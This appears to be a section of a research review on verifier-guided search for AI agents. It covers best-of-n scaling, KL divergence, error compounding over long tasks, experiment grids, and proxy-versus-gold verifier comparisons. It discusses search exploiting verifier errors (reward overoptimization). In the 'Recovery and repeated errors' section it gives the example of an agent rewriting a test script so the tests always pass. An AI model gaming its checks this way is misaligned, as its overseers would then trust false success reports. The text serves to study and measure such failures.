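Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work this out for a fixed share of correct answers. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread for correct and wrong answers, and correct answers have the higher average, best-of-n approaches 100% success. It rises and then falls only if the wrong answers' scores are more spread out. The turning point is then roughly

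n* = exp(D² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²),

where D is now the difference in average score, and σ_w and σ_c are the spreads of the wrong and correct answers' scores. What matters is the difference between the two spreads, so a very noisy scorer can be safe if it is equally noisy about both. The turning point is also extremely sensitive. With D = 1 and σ_c = 1, it comes at about 7 candidates if σ_w is 1.5 and at about 270,000 if σ_w is 1.2.

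Yano and colleagues examined scores from six reward models, using 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often had a larger spread. The conditions under which accuracy eventually declines are therefore common, and in some settings accuracy did rise and then fall. The theory is less useful for predicting when the decline will begin, because a small error in the estimated spreads can move the turning point by orders of magnitude.

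Real scores need not follow a normal distribution, and many have a maximum. Iyengar derives a limit that covers those cases. As n grows, best-of-n success on a task approaches the share of its highest-scoring outputs that are correct. If a test suite's top score means that every test passed, the limit is the share of fully passing programs that are correct. For a judge that scores out of ten, it is the share of outputs scored ten that are correct. An experimenter can estimate this share by getting gold labels for top-scoring outputs, few of which appear in a random sample.

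A verifier's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on those outputs. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far best-of-n can fall short of a good reference policy, using the verifier's average squared error on the model's ordinary outputs. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The other part grows with √n times the verifier's typical error. The paper also constructs cases where the shortfall grows with √n. An output that a model produces on average once in 1,000 samples barely affects a verifier's average error, but a set of 1,000 samples contains it 63% of the time. If that output is wrong and has the highest score, best-of-n will select it whenever it appears. This is a worst case, and many verifiers will not have such an error.

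### How far selection moves the agent

Selection makes some outputs more likely than they were under the model alone. Researchers often measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each output, it takes the logarithm of how many times likelier selection made it, then averages over the outputs that selection produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The usual formula for best-of-n is

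ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives 1.84 nats for n = 16.

In per-step search, these divergences add up across steps. A run's probability is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the environment's responses. Selection changes only the action probabilities, and taking the logarithm turns their product into a sum. Choosing among 16 candidates at each of 50 steps therefore gives a divergence of 50 × 1.84, or about 92 nats. Choosing once among 800 complete runs gives only 5.7 nats, even though it requires 40,000 actions and the per-step search requires 800. With 800 actions, whole-trajectory search could compare 16 runs, for a divergence of 1.84 nats.

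A divergence of 92 nats means that the selected runs are typically about 10^40 times more likely than they were without selection. No practical number of whole-run samples could find such runs. Per-step search is attractive because it can find them, but this is also a concern because developers will probably have no experience of how the verifier behaves on runs so unlike the agent's usual ones.

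These figures are upper limits, because the usual formula can overstate the divergence but never understate it. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves this and gives the example of a model with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most pick the better output every time, which doubles its probability, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. Agents often propose the same command several times, so the formula can overstate their divergence too. If an agent had only two equally likely actions at every step, 50 steps of selection could produce at most 35 nats.

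The divergence measures how much selection changes the agent's choices, but not whether those changes are improvements. A verifier that always picks the correct action can produce the same number of nats as one that always picks the shortest. Some of the changes may also be irrelevant, such as a preference for one of two equivalent commands. An experimenter can use nats to compare how much different search designs change the agent's choices, but still needs gold labels to find out the effect of those changes.

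### Surviving a long run

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, calculate how the risk of a bad choice accumulates over the steps of a solution. They call a partial solution viable if some continuation of it still reaches the correct answer. They assume that:

- the verifier's score is the true value plus a bounded bias and independent, normally distributed noise, and neither the noise nor the limit on the bias grows with depth;
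- the agent samples its candidate continuations independently;
- the search keeps one candidate per step and cannot go back, so losing viability is permanent.

For any cut-off score, the risk of picking a non-viable candidate at one step is at least the chance that every viable candidate scores below the cut-off while at least one non-viable candidate scores above it. Suppose one of 16 candidates is viable, and its expected score is two noise standard deviations above that of the others. If the cut-off is half a standard deviation below the viable candidate's expected score, the viable candidate falls below it 31% of the time. Each of the others exceeds it 6.7% of the time, so at least one of the 15 does so 65% of the time. The search therefore picks a non-viable candidate with a probability of at least 0.31 × 0.65, or 20%.

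If δ_t is this kind of lower bound at step t, given everything that happened earlier, then

probability of staying viable for T steps ≤ E[(1 − δ_1)(1 − δ_2) … (1 − δ_T)],

where E averages over possible histories. With a 20% risk at every step, at most 11% of runs survive ten steps. With a 2% risk, at most 36% survive fifty. Keeping w candidates instead of one helps because at least w non-viable candidates then have to score above the cut-off. It reduces the risk at each step but doesn't eliminate it.

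The product bound holds under these assumptions, but it doesn't show that the verifier causes the failures. An agent choosing at random from those 16 candidates would lose viability 94% of the time at each step. Long solutions are hard with or without search, and independent noise alone only makes the verifier less helpful. Search does worse than no search only if the verifier's errors favor wrong candidates. The bound also covers only real success, not the approval rate, so it can't predict the gap between them.

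The experiments give some reason to doubt step-by-step selection. Joo and Klabjan compared it with best-of-n using the same process reward model, across two language models, four math benchmarks and two search budgets. Step-by-step selection won 5 of the 16 comparisons, lost 9 and tied 2, though some differences were tiny and two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each. Selecting partial solutions that scored high and differed from one another gave the best or equal-best result in 14 of the 16 settings. That fits the idea that similar candidates share scoring errors, so a varied set is less exposed to any one error.

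There is a theoretical argument for step-by-step search on long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 80% of the time, it gets 50 in a row right about once in 70,000 runs, and best-of-n can select a correct run only if the sample contains one. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that a version of beam search can keep the best answer with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with length, while the known guarantees for best-of-n can require exponentially many.

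Their method ranks partial answers by the model's own estimated probabilities and uses the reward model only on the finished candidates. It also requires the best answer to be more probable than every alternative, by some margin, at every length. Even then, the guarantee includes a term for the reward model's errors that can grow exponentially with length, and extra sampling doesn't reduce it. He and colleagues construct cases where errors of that size occur. Step-by-step search can therefore find a correct run that the reward model still fails to recognize.

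### Recovery and repeated errors

An agent that runs a command and sees it fail can often undo the damage. Suppose each step breaks a sound run with probability 2% and repairs a broken run with probability r. Without repair, 36% of runs are sound after 50 steps and 2% after 200. If r is 18%, the share of sound runs settles at 90% within about 20 steps. In that case, longer tasks need not have lower success rates or larger gaps. If r is only 1%, 48% of runs are sound after 50 steps, and the share keeps falling toward a third.

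Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) show in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that backtracking can help even when the verifier is poor at choosing the next step. In one example, the verifier's score lags by a step, so it gives every candidate for the current step the same score, and choosing by that score is no better than choosing at random. But the score does show whether the previous step was good, so a search that can undo that step can still use it. They design a sampling method that sometimes backtracks and prove that, for a broad class of verifier errors, its accuracy does not degrade with length. The proof covers text generation, where undoing a step only requires deleting text, but many of an agent's actions are harder to undo.

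Evidence from agents suggests that the repair rate is often low. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents fail on long tasks because they rarely catch or reverse a single early mistake, not because they make more mistakes than on short tasks. The gap also depends on which mistakes they catch. A crash is easy to notice, and the tests would probably have caught it anyway, so repairing it raises both the pass rate and the gold success rate. A mistake that causes no visible failure is less likely to be repaired and more likely to pass the tests. Recovery can therefore make an agent much more successful while removing few of its false positives.

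The chained model's other weak point is its assumption that errors at different steps are unrelated. In that model, each accepted step is correct 80% of the time, and precision falls to 0.12% after 30 steps. Suppose instead that the verifier accepts a wrong output at every step on 20% of tasks and makes no false approvals on the rest. If it approves both kinds of task equally often, precision is 80% at one step and still 80% at 30. The single-step measurements are identical in the two cases, so an experimenter can't use them to predict precision on long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* finds that long runs tend either to go well or to derail completely, which looks more like the result of shared causes than of many small independent errors.

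Different verifiers can make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of 500 math problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Because of such shared errors, adding judges to a majority vote can reduce precision. With many candidates, precision falls if voting increases the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. The judges met this condition on the math problems but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

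An exploit that works at every step combines a rare discovery with a lasting effect. For example, an agent might change the test script so that it always reports success. Suppose one proposed action in 1,000 does this, and the verifier always prefers it. The chance that the search finds it depends on the total number of proposals:

| Proposals per step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 4.9% |
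| 8 | 7.7% | 33.0% |

The effects of search and length nearly multiply, because eight times as many proposals per step and five times as many steps give the agent 40 times as many chances to find the exploit. If the effects added, the last figure would be 11.6%. Once the agent has found the exploit, later steps add no further false approvals, because the tests already pass whatever the agent does.

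Searching over whole trajectories does not reduce the risk from this exploit. Eight separate runs of 50 steps also contain 400 proposals, so if the verifier prefers runs that use the exploit to runs that don't, the chance of selecting one is again 33%, even though the divergence is at most 1.2 nats for the eight whole runs and 60 for the per-step search.

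## Setting up the grid of search budgets and task lengths

To test these predictions, an experiment has to vary the search budget and the task length separately. Both can be defined in several ways, and a careless definition can make the gap between verifier scores and ground truth appear to widen when it doesn't, or hide real widening.

### Counting the search

Suppose an agent works on a 40-step task and may propose 320 actions in total. It can spend them in at least four ways:

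| Design | Actions executed | Choices the verifier makes | Scores needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step search, 8 candidates | 40 | 40, each picking 1 of 8 | 320 |
| Beam search, 2 survivors with 4 continuations each | 80 | 40, each picking 2 of 8 | 320 |
| Whole-trajectory search, 8 runs | 320 | 1, picking 1 of 8 | 8 |
| Sequential refinement, 8 rounds | 320 | none | up to 7 verdicts the agent can act on |

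The table assumes that the verifier scores each candidate separately, and that in the top two designs it does so before the action runs. "A budget of eight" could describe any of the four rows, though they give the agent very different opportunities to exploit the verifier. The main grid should therefore use only one design. If the agent can also run the proxy tests freely, the experimenter should cap or at least log those runs, because they aren't included in the number of candidates.

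VG-Search, a method from Chen and colleagues, has an adjustable interval g between verifier checks. Ordinary beam search and best-of-n are at the two ends of the range of this interval. In each cycle, the verifier keeps the best B₁ candidates (B₁ is the beam width). The model extends each one by g − 1 steps without a check, then writes B₂ alternatives for its next step (B₂ is the branching factor).

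For a solution of L steps, this takes about

B₁ · (g − 1 + B₂) · L/g generated steps and B₁ · B₂ · L/g verifier scores.

With 40 steps, one survivor and eight alternatives per choice, checking every step takes 320 generated steps and 320 scores. Checking every fourth step takes 110 generated steps and 80 scores, because the verifier still chooses among eight candidates each time but makes only ten choices instead of 40.

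The best interval between verifier checks also depends on the model. On a set of 500 math problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached about 88% accuracy with a check at every third step. With a check at every step, it needed four times as much computation to reach 87.5%. Llama-3.2-3B, which is weaker at math, did best with a check at every step. Changing the interval along with the number of candidates would mix two effects, so an experimenter should either fix the interval or treat it as a third variable.

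### Defining length

The number of steps an agent takes is an unreliable measure of task length because search can shorten runs, as it did in the experiment by Bhandari and colleagues. Sorting runs by steps taken would put many heavily searched runs in the "short" group, even though the tasks were the same.

It can also make verifiers look better on long tasks than they are. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) grouped runs on two computer-use benchmarks by length and found that language-model verifiers tended to do better on the longer ones. But a run can also be long because a weak agent got stuck, and that failure may be easy to spot. The paper notes that current benchmarks make it hard to separate the effect of length from that of agent strength.

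Length should therefore be measured as a property of the task. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, define a task's intrinsic horizon as the fewest effective actions an optimal agent needs to complete it. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an intrinsic horizon of eight actions, however many a given agent takes. Determining the intrinsic horizon requires an expert demonstration, a solver or a formal specification.

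Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, estimate something similar by experiment. They tell an agent that it has at most 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 turns, stop it at that limit, and record the smallest limit at which either of two models passes. This measures how often the agent has to read an output before deciding what to do next. For example, a hundred independent file edits need only one turn because they fit into one script.

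Many supposedly long tasks were short. Of 296 solved tasks from four automatically generated datasets, 94% passed within three turns. One of those datasets, TMax, has a reported average of 16.3 turns per task, but most of its tasks passed in a single turn. An experimenter who used such tasks as the long end of a grid could find no effect of length simply because the length did not vary. Huang and colleagues also built 105 deeper tasks. One of their models solved 54 of them, 44 of which needed a limit of at least 40 turns.

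The time a task takes a skilled person is useful for judging its practical importance, but it doesn't reliably predict how many steps an agent will need. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that document tasks taking people 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same duration need 15 to 25. *SpecBench* measures task length by the size of the finished code instead. Whichever measure experimenters choose, they should fix each task's length label before the runs and record the steps, tokens and time used as results.

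### Separating length from difficulty

Longer tasks are usually harder in other ways too. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) distinguish three reasons an agent may fail more often on them. There are more stages to get right, the individual stages may be harder, and the agent's earlier work may make later stages harder. If an agent completes each of four separate repairs 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it should complete all four 41% of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, something besides the number of repairs is lowering its success, but the success rate alone doesn't show what.

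In a study of search, an effect of task difficulty could easily be mistaken for an effect of task length. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared verifier-guided search with plain repeated sampling. Guided search did better with few samples and worse with many, and it fell further behind on harder problems. If the long tasks in a grid are also the hard ones, the same pattern would look like an interaction between search budget and task length.

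**Chaining subtasks of known difficulty.** *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Every turn was equally hard, so tasks differed only in length. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but the share of its runs without a mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that share would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

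For agents, Wang and colleagues chain several independent tasks into a single workflow. This adds some coordination work but can miss the effect of building on earlier mistakes, which can be large. In ChainSWE, a benchmark that Peng and colleagues review, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each started from correct code and 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier changes. A good grid would include some chains in which each part depends on the one before.

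Cutting one task at several lengths lets each task serve as its own comparison. For example, a 40-step database migration might have natural stopping points after 5, 10 and 20 steps. Huang and colleagues' tasks suit this design because they have three to six segments, each with its own tests. The segments also depend on one another. When the researchers removed a key step from one segment's reference solution, the next segment failed in 84% of cases.

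This remedy requires a verifier and a gold label at every cut. The later part of a task may also be harder than the earlier part. An experimenter can check by starting some runs at step 20 from a correct state and comparing them with runs in which the agent reached that step on its own. Peng and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison, with the same agent, tools and budget in both conditions.

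**Matching on single-attempt success.** The experimenter selects short and long tasks that the agent solves equally often without search. This takes little effort, but it selects long tasks with unusually easy steps. If errors are independent, a five-step task with a 50% success rate needs 87% accuracy per step, while a 40-step task needs 98%. When tasks are selected because the agent solved them 50% of the time in a small pilot, their measured success rates will also move closer to their true values on rerunning, so the main analysis should use new runs.

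**Statistical adjustment** means using the tasks as they are and estimating the effect of length while holding other measured properties constant. Huang and colleagues did this for 105 tasks from two human-curated benchmarks. After they accounted for the amount of work, measured in lines of the reference solution, deeper tasks still had lower pass rates (a rank correlation of −0.31). After they accounted for depth, the number of turns a model took had no clear relationship with the pass rate. However, adjustment can correct only for measured properties, and lines of code are a rough measure of difficulty.

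Cutting tasks is the best choice where intermediate gold labels exist, and dependent chains are the next best. Matching and adjustment are more useful as checks on existing data.

### Crossing the two axes

Many experiments vary the number of candidates on tasks of one length, or vary length with one search setting. Together they can show what each change does alone, but not what happens on long tasks with heavy search. The grid therefore needs every combination, on the same tasks. With per-step search, the number of actions the agent has to propose for one task is:

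| Candidates per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 75 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |
| 16 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 | 1,200 |
| 64 | 320 | 640 | 1,280 | 2,560 | 4,800 |
| Total | 425 | 850 | 1,700 | 3,400 | 6,375 |

Running 60 tasks three times each requires 1,147,500 proposed actions. The agent executes only 54,000 of them, one per step.

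Runs in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) averaged 239 rounds of interaction, 9.8 million tokens and $10.80, or about 4.5 cents per round. At that rate, the full grid would cost about $52,000 before any verifier calls. The actual cost could be well below that, because short runs have less text to reread and candidates for the same step share a prompt. Verifier calls could raise it, since a judge that compares every pair among 64 candidates makes 2,016 comparisons at each step.

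The 64-candidate row contains three quarters of the proposals. Dropping it cuts the total to 283,500 and still leaves a sixteenfold range of budgets. This is sensible for a first experiment, though it would miss any harm that begins only with very wide search.

The grid also contains six pairs of cells with the same number of proposals, such as 64 candidates for 5 steps and 16 candidates for 20 steps (320 each). These pairs help distinguish explanations for a gap. If the cause is a lasting exploit that appears once in 1,000 proposals, the search has a 27% chance of finding it in either cell. If the cause is a small bias that favors wrong actions at every choice, the cell with 20 choices should usually do worse. By the usual formula, selection can also move the agent up to 37 nats in that cell, against 16 in the other. Since the two cells differ in task length, the experimenter should first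 compare each with the one-candidate cell at its own length.

### Random and gold selection

Random selection shows how good the candidates are on average without a verifier. If the agent draws its candidates independently from the same prompt, picking one at random is equivalent to drawing only one, so the one-candidate row already provides this control. But some systems ask the model to list eight different actions in a single reply, and the eighth may be worse than the first. The experimenter then has to run random selection separately at each budget, or the effect of asking for variety will look like an effect of the verifier.

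Gold selection shows the best result that selection could have achieved. When the candidates are whole runs, this is pass@k. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports the success rates of a single attempt, the verifier's choice and gold selection for the same sets of runs.

For per-step search, gold selection requires a correct judgment of every proposed action, which rarely exists. The robotics experiment by Khattar and colleagues was able to use an accurate simulator. For software tasks, an experimenter could continue the run from each candidate action several times and measure how often it succeeds. With 16 candidates, four continuations each and 20 steps, this takes 12,160 additional steps for a single run whose search needed 320 proposals, so it is practical for at most a small sample of steps.

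If the judge is noisy, the evaluation also needs a second score for the chosen candidate. Suppose a judge approves each of eight equally flawed candidates half the time, at random. It will approve at least one of them 99.6% of the time, but if it scores the chosen candidate again, it will approve only half the time. Shah and Li (2026) prove in *Holdout Best-of-N* that an evaluation can avoid this inflation by using separate scores to select the winner and to estimate its value. Reporting both approval rates separates luck, which the second score removes, from errors the judge makes every time.

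### Estimating best-of-n from one pool

For whole-trajectory search, one pool of finished runs can serve every budget. *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a language model to answer questions using a web browser, describes the method. For each task, the experimenter collects N runs and sorts them from the lowest proxy score to the highest. The run in position i is the winner in

C(i − 1, n − 1) ÷ C(N, n)

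of all possible selections of n runs, because the other n − 1 must come from the i − 1 runs below it. Multiplying each run's gold label by this weight and adding up the results gives the gold success rate of best-of-n. Using the verifier's approvals instead of gold labels gives the approval rate.

Here is an invented pool of six runs, in which the highest-scoring run is wrong:

| Position by score | Gold label | Verifier | Weight for n = 2 | Weight for n = 3 |
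|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | rejects | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | right | rejects | 1/15 | 0 |
| 3 | wrong | rejects | 2/15 | 1/20 |
| 4 | right | approves | 3/15 | 3/20 |
| 5 | right | approves | 4/15 | 6/20 |
| 6 | wrong | approves | 5/15 | 10/20 |

With one run, the approval rate and the gold success rate are both 50%. With two, approval is 80% and gold success is 53%. With three, approval rises to 95% and gold success falls to 45%. With all six, the verifier always approves a wrong run. A real estimate would average these figures over many tasks.

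Test suites often give several runs the same score. Shah and Li average the weights within each tied group, because otherwise the result would depend on the order in which the runs are stored.

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, used a pool of 512 stored answers to each of 1,319 grade-school math problems. For all three language models tested, the proxy score kept rising with n while accuracy peaked and then fell. They also warn against choosing the budget with the best estimate, because it may rank first by chance. Their safer rule computes confidence bounds that hold for all the budgets at once and picks the budget with the largest guaranteed improvement over a single answer. If no improvement is guaranteed, it uses a single answer.

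The pool should be several times larger than the largest n of interest, because the estimate for each task depends on only one run when n equals N.

This method fails for per-step search because each choice changes what the agent sees next. A pool of ordinary runs contains few or none of the states that an agent reaches by repeatedly taking the best of 16 actions.

Sharing candidates between budgets doesn't help either. If the 4-candidate search uses a random four of the 16-candidate search's proposals, the two searches select the same action a quarter of the time, and do so for five steps in a row in only about one in 1,000 runs. Storing every possible branch with four candidates per step would require 1,364 actions for five steps and about 10²⁴ for forty. Each cell of a per-step grid therefore needs its own runs.

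### Testing for compounding

In the chained example of the previous section, each step multiplied precision by 0.8. The logarithm of precision therefore fell in a straight line as steps were added. This is what independent errors produce, and it can look dramatic without any step being riskier than the last. Compounding in the stronger sense means that earlier errors make later ones more likely, so precision falls below the line. (Peng and colleagues use "error compounding" for the ordinary multiplication.)

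Suppose precision is 90% on five-step tasks. The line then predicts 81% at ten steps, 66% at twenty and 43% at forty. If measured precision at forty steps is 25%, the predicted value is 1.7 times the measured one. Peng and colleagues recommend reporting the natural logarithm of this ratio, which is 0.54 here. They call it the horizon residual when they apply it to success rates. They also recommend fixing the prediction before running the full-length tasks.

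One model for the whole grid is

−ln P = L · (a + b·m) + L² · (c + d·m),

where P is precision, L is the number of steps, and m counts fourfold increases in candidates (0, 1, 2 and 3 for 1, 4, 16 and 64). The coefficients separate four effects:

- a is the loss of precision per step without search.
- b is the additional loss per step each time the number of candidates quadruples.
- c is the bend in the line without search, which is positive if errors compound.
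- d is the change in that bend as search increases.

If b is positive while c and d are zero, more search makes every step's approvals less reliable, but errors don't compound. A positive d means more search makes compounding worse. The experimenter should fit the model to the counts of right and wrong approvals, because the logarithm of precision is undefined when the observed precision is zero.

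A good fit to a straight line is weak evidence that the risk is constant. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine older models on four kinds of synthetic task. A curve that assumes constant risk per step fitted the success rates better than two other curves in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet within the long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Sinha and colleagues found one cause by inserting errors into the record of a model's earlier answers. The more errors they inserted, the worse the model did on later turns, though models that reason before answering were largely unaffected.

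Mixing tasks of different difficulty can bend the line in the other direction. Suppose half the tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and half carry 10%. Average success is 77% at five steps, so a straight line would give 12% at forty. The actual average is 34%, because the easier half still succeeds two thirds of the time. The average bends even though each task follows a straight line, and this bend could hide real compounding.

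This problem has made it harder to interpret data from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that the data fitted well with a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time, which would mean that doubling a task's length squares the success rate. In 2026 Ord concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of success rate against task length can't show such a decline, because a mixture of tasks with constant or even rising risk can produce the same curve.

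Repeated runs of a task can help show whether the risk of failure per step rises during a run. If the risk is constant, two runs of a ten-step task face the same total risk as one run of a twenty-step task. The two short runs should therefore both succeed as often as the long run does, even if tasks differ in difficulty. If the risk rises, they will both succeed more often, because neither reaches the riskier later steps. The comparison requires independent runs and a similar mix of difficulty at each length.

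Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's data. In the older release, the five strongest models all showed signs of rising risk. In the newer release, the result depended on the source of the human times, and none of ten strong models clearly showed rising risk on tasks with measured human times. Signs of rising risk could also mean that difficulty grows faster than human time, so Zhao recommends observing the same task at several lengths.

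The set of approved tasks changes with length as well as with the search budget. If the verifier approves 99% of steps on the easy half of the tasks and 90% on the hard half, the easy half accounts for 62% of approvals at five steps and 98% at forty. Precision on long tasks will therefore look better than it would with the original mix. The earlier remedy of comparing only tasks approved in both cells leaves out the hard tasks that may matter most. Also reporting false positives as a share of all runs keeps the denominator the same in every cell.

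The number of approvals can also be very small. With three runs of 60 tasks, each cell has 180 runs. If the verifier approves 18% of them, as it did at thirty steps in the chained example, precision is estimated from about 32 outputs. Adding tasks is usually better than repeating the same ones, because repeated runs tend to agree. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.6, the 180 runs carry about as much information as 82 independent ones, and the standard error of a 50% success rate is 5.5 points instead of 3.7.

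The experimenter should therefore compute confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks. The experimenter draws 60 tasks at random with replacement, keeps every run of each task in all 16 cells, refits the model, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the results gives the interval. If several tasks come from the same codebase or template, the experimenter should draw whole families of tasks, as Zhao did.

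Finally, whether search and length interact depends on the scale. Suppose a is 0.01, b is 0.005, and there is no compounding:

| | 5 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Precision with 1 candidate | 95% | 67% |
| Precision with 64 candidates | 88% | 37% |
| Difference in percentage points | 7 | 30 |
| Ratio of −ln P, 64 candidates to 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In percentage points, search lowers precision over four times as much on the long tasks. On the ratio scale, search and task length do not interact, because search multiplies the risk per step by 2.5 at either length. Percentage points are the right scale for someone deciding how much to trust an approved output, while the logarithmic model is better for explaining why precision fell. An experimenter should choose the main scale before seeing the results and publish the counts for all 16 cells, so that others can check the conclusion on another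 scale.

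## Comparing a proxy verifier with a stronger one in controlled tests

Testing a grid of search budgets requires far more gold labels than people can supply, so experimenters can use two automatic judges of different strength instead. The search uses only the weaker judge's scores, while the stronger judge provides the gold labels. The experimenter raises the search budget and plots both judges' scores for the selected outputs. If the weaker judge's score keeps rising while the stronger judge's score falls, the search is probably exploiting the weaker judge's errors.

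The main advantage of using a stronger verifier as the reference is the number of labels it can produce. Scoring 60,000 answers to each of 100 prompts takes six million judgments, which is feasible for a model but not for human experts. The experimenter can therefore plot a full curve instead of a few points.

The method's main weakness is that it can't detect errors that both judges make. Suppose the weaker judge approves 90 of 100 selected outputs, the stronger judge approves 75, and only 60 are right. The measured gap between the judges is 15 points, but the weaker judge's approval rate is 30 points too high. More search can make this worse because it favors outputs that the weaker judge wrongly approves, and the stronger judge will wrongly approve some of those too. If the stronger judge's scores rise with more search, that is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a fall would be of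 harm.

### A large reward model as the gold label

In their 2022 experiment, Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model (a model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer) as the gold standard. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used 90% of those labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. A separate language model wrote n answers to each prompt, and a proxy picked one.

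They found that the gold score of the chosen answer followed a simple curve:

gold score = d · (α − β · d),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, ln n − (n − 1)/n. The coefficient α sets how fast search helps at first, and β sets how fast the benefit disappears. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so search could go further before it did harm.

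The best number of answers to sample, n, is extremely sensitive to β. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the score peaks at about 1,400 answers. If β is halved to 0.1, it peaks at about 200 billion, although the peak score only doubles. A developer with a rough estimate of β could therefore predict the best achievable score fairly well but have little idea how many answers to sample.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well when they tested it at up to n = 60,000. But those 60 times as many answers increased d by only 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. Choosing among 16 actions at each of 50 steps can give a d of 9.6, far outside the range they tested. They also found that reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they warn against using divergence to compare different methods. The formula is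 therefore a poor basis for predicting how per-step search will affect an agent.

If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent noise, with the gold score and the noise both normally distributed, the gold score would have risen more slowly than the proxy's but would not have fallen. Gao and colleagues think the gold score fell mainly because search found answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

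Gao and colleagues also compared answers from two language models, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from search, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, so it did not exploit the proxy sooner. Neither model could deliberately manipulate a judge, and they caution that their curves may not hold for models that can.

They found no clean formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons between answers to 1,000 prompts. The gain in gold score grew roughly with

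√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on divergence. Curves of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

The ln M term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If answer quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of 2M answers is better than average by at most about σ√(2 ln 2M). Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises this ceiling by only 21%. The theory also implies that the number of candidates worth searching grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons. It assumes that comparisons reveal nothing about answers outside the dataset, which is too pessimistic for a reward model that generalizes well.

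In both experiments, the proxies were trained on the gold model's labels, so the results measure how badly a small model imitates a large one. If the gold model gives high scores to confident but wrong answers, the proxies learn to do the same, and the experiment counts those scores as correct. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

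### An extended test suite as the gold label

Test suites allow a cleaner comparison than reward models because adding tests to a suite makes it stricter, while a larger reward model is only presumed to be better. Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval's original tests as the proxy and HumanEval+, which adds many more tests for the same exercises, as the gold label. Programs with bugs that both suites miss still count as correct, so the measured error rates may be too low.

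They generated at least 200 programs per exercise with each model and ran those that passed the original tests on the extended ones. Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. Iyengar's later comparison of 17 models seems to contradict this, because the original tests accepted a larger share of the stronger models' wrong programs. But the two results use different denominators, as these invented counts for 100 programs show:

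| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong but passing | 5 | 3 |
| Wrong and failing | 75 | 7 |
| Share of wrong programs that pass | 6% | 30% |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 20% | 3% |

The strong model's rare mistakes are harder to catch, but there are so few of them that its passing programs are still more reliable.

This limits how much a weak model can gain from repeated attempts. If 80% of its passing programs are right and a stronger model solves 90% of exercises in one attempt, no number of attempts will let the weak model catch up using the same tests. Stroebl and colleagues found several models that could not catch up with GPT-4o for this reason. Most of the effect came from a subset of exercises with poor tests, so improving those tests might remove much of it.

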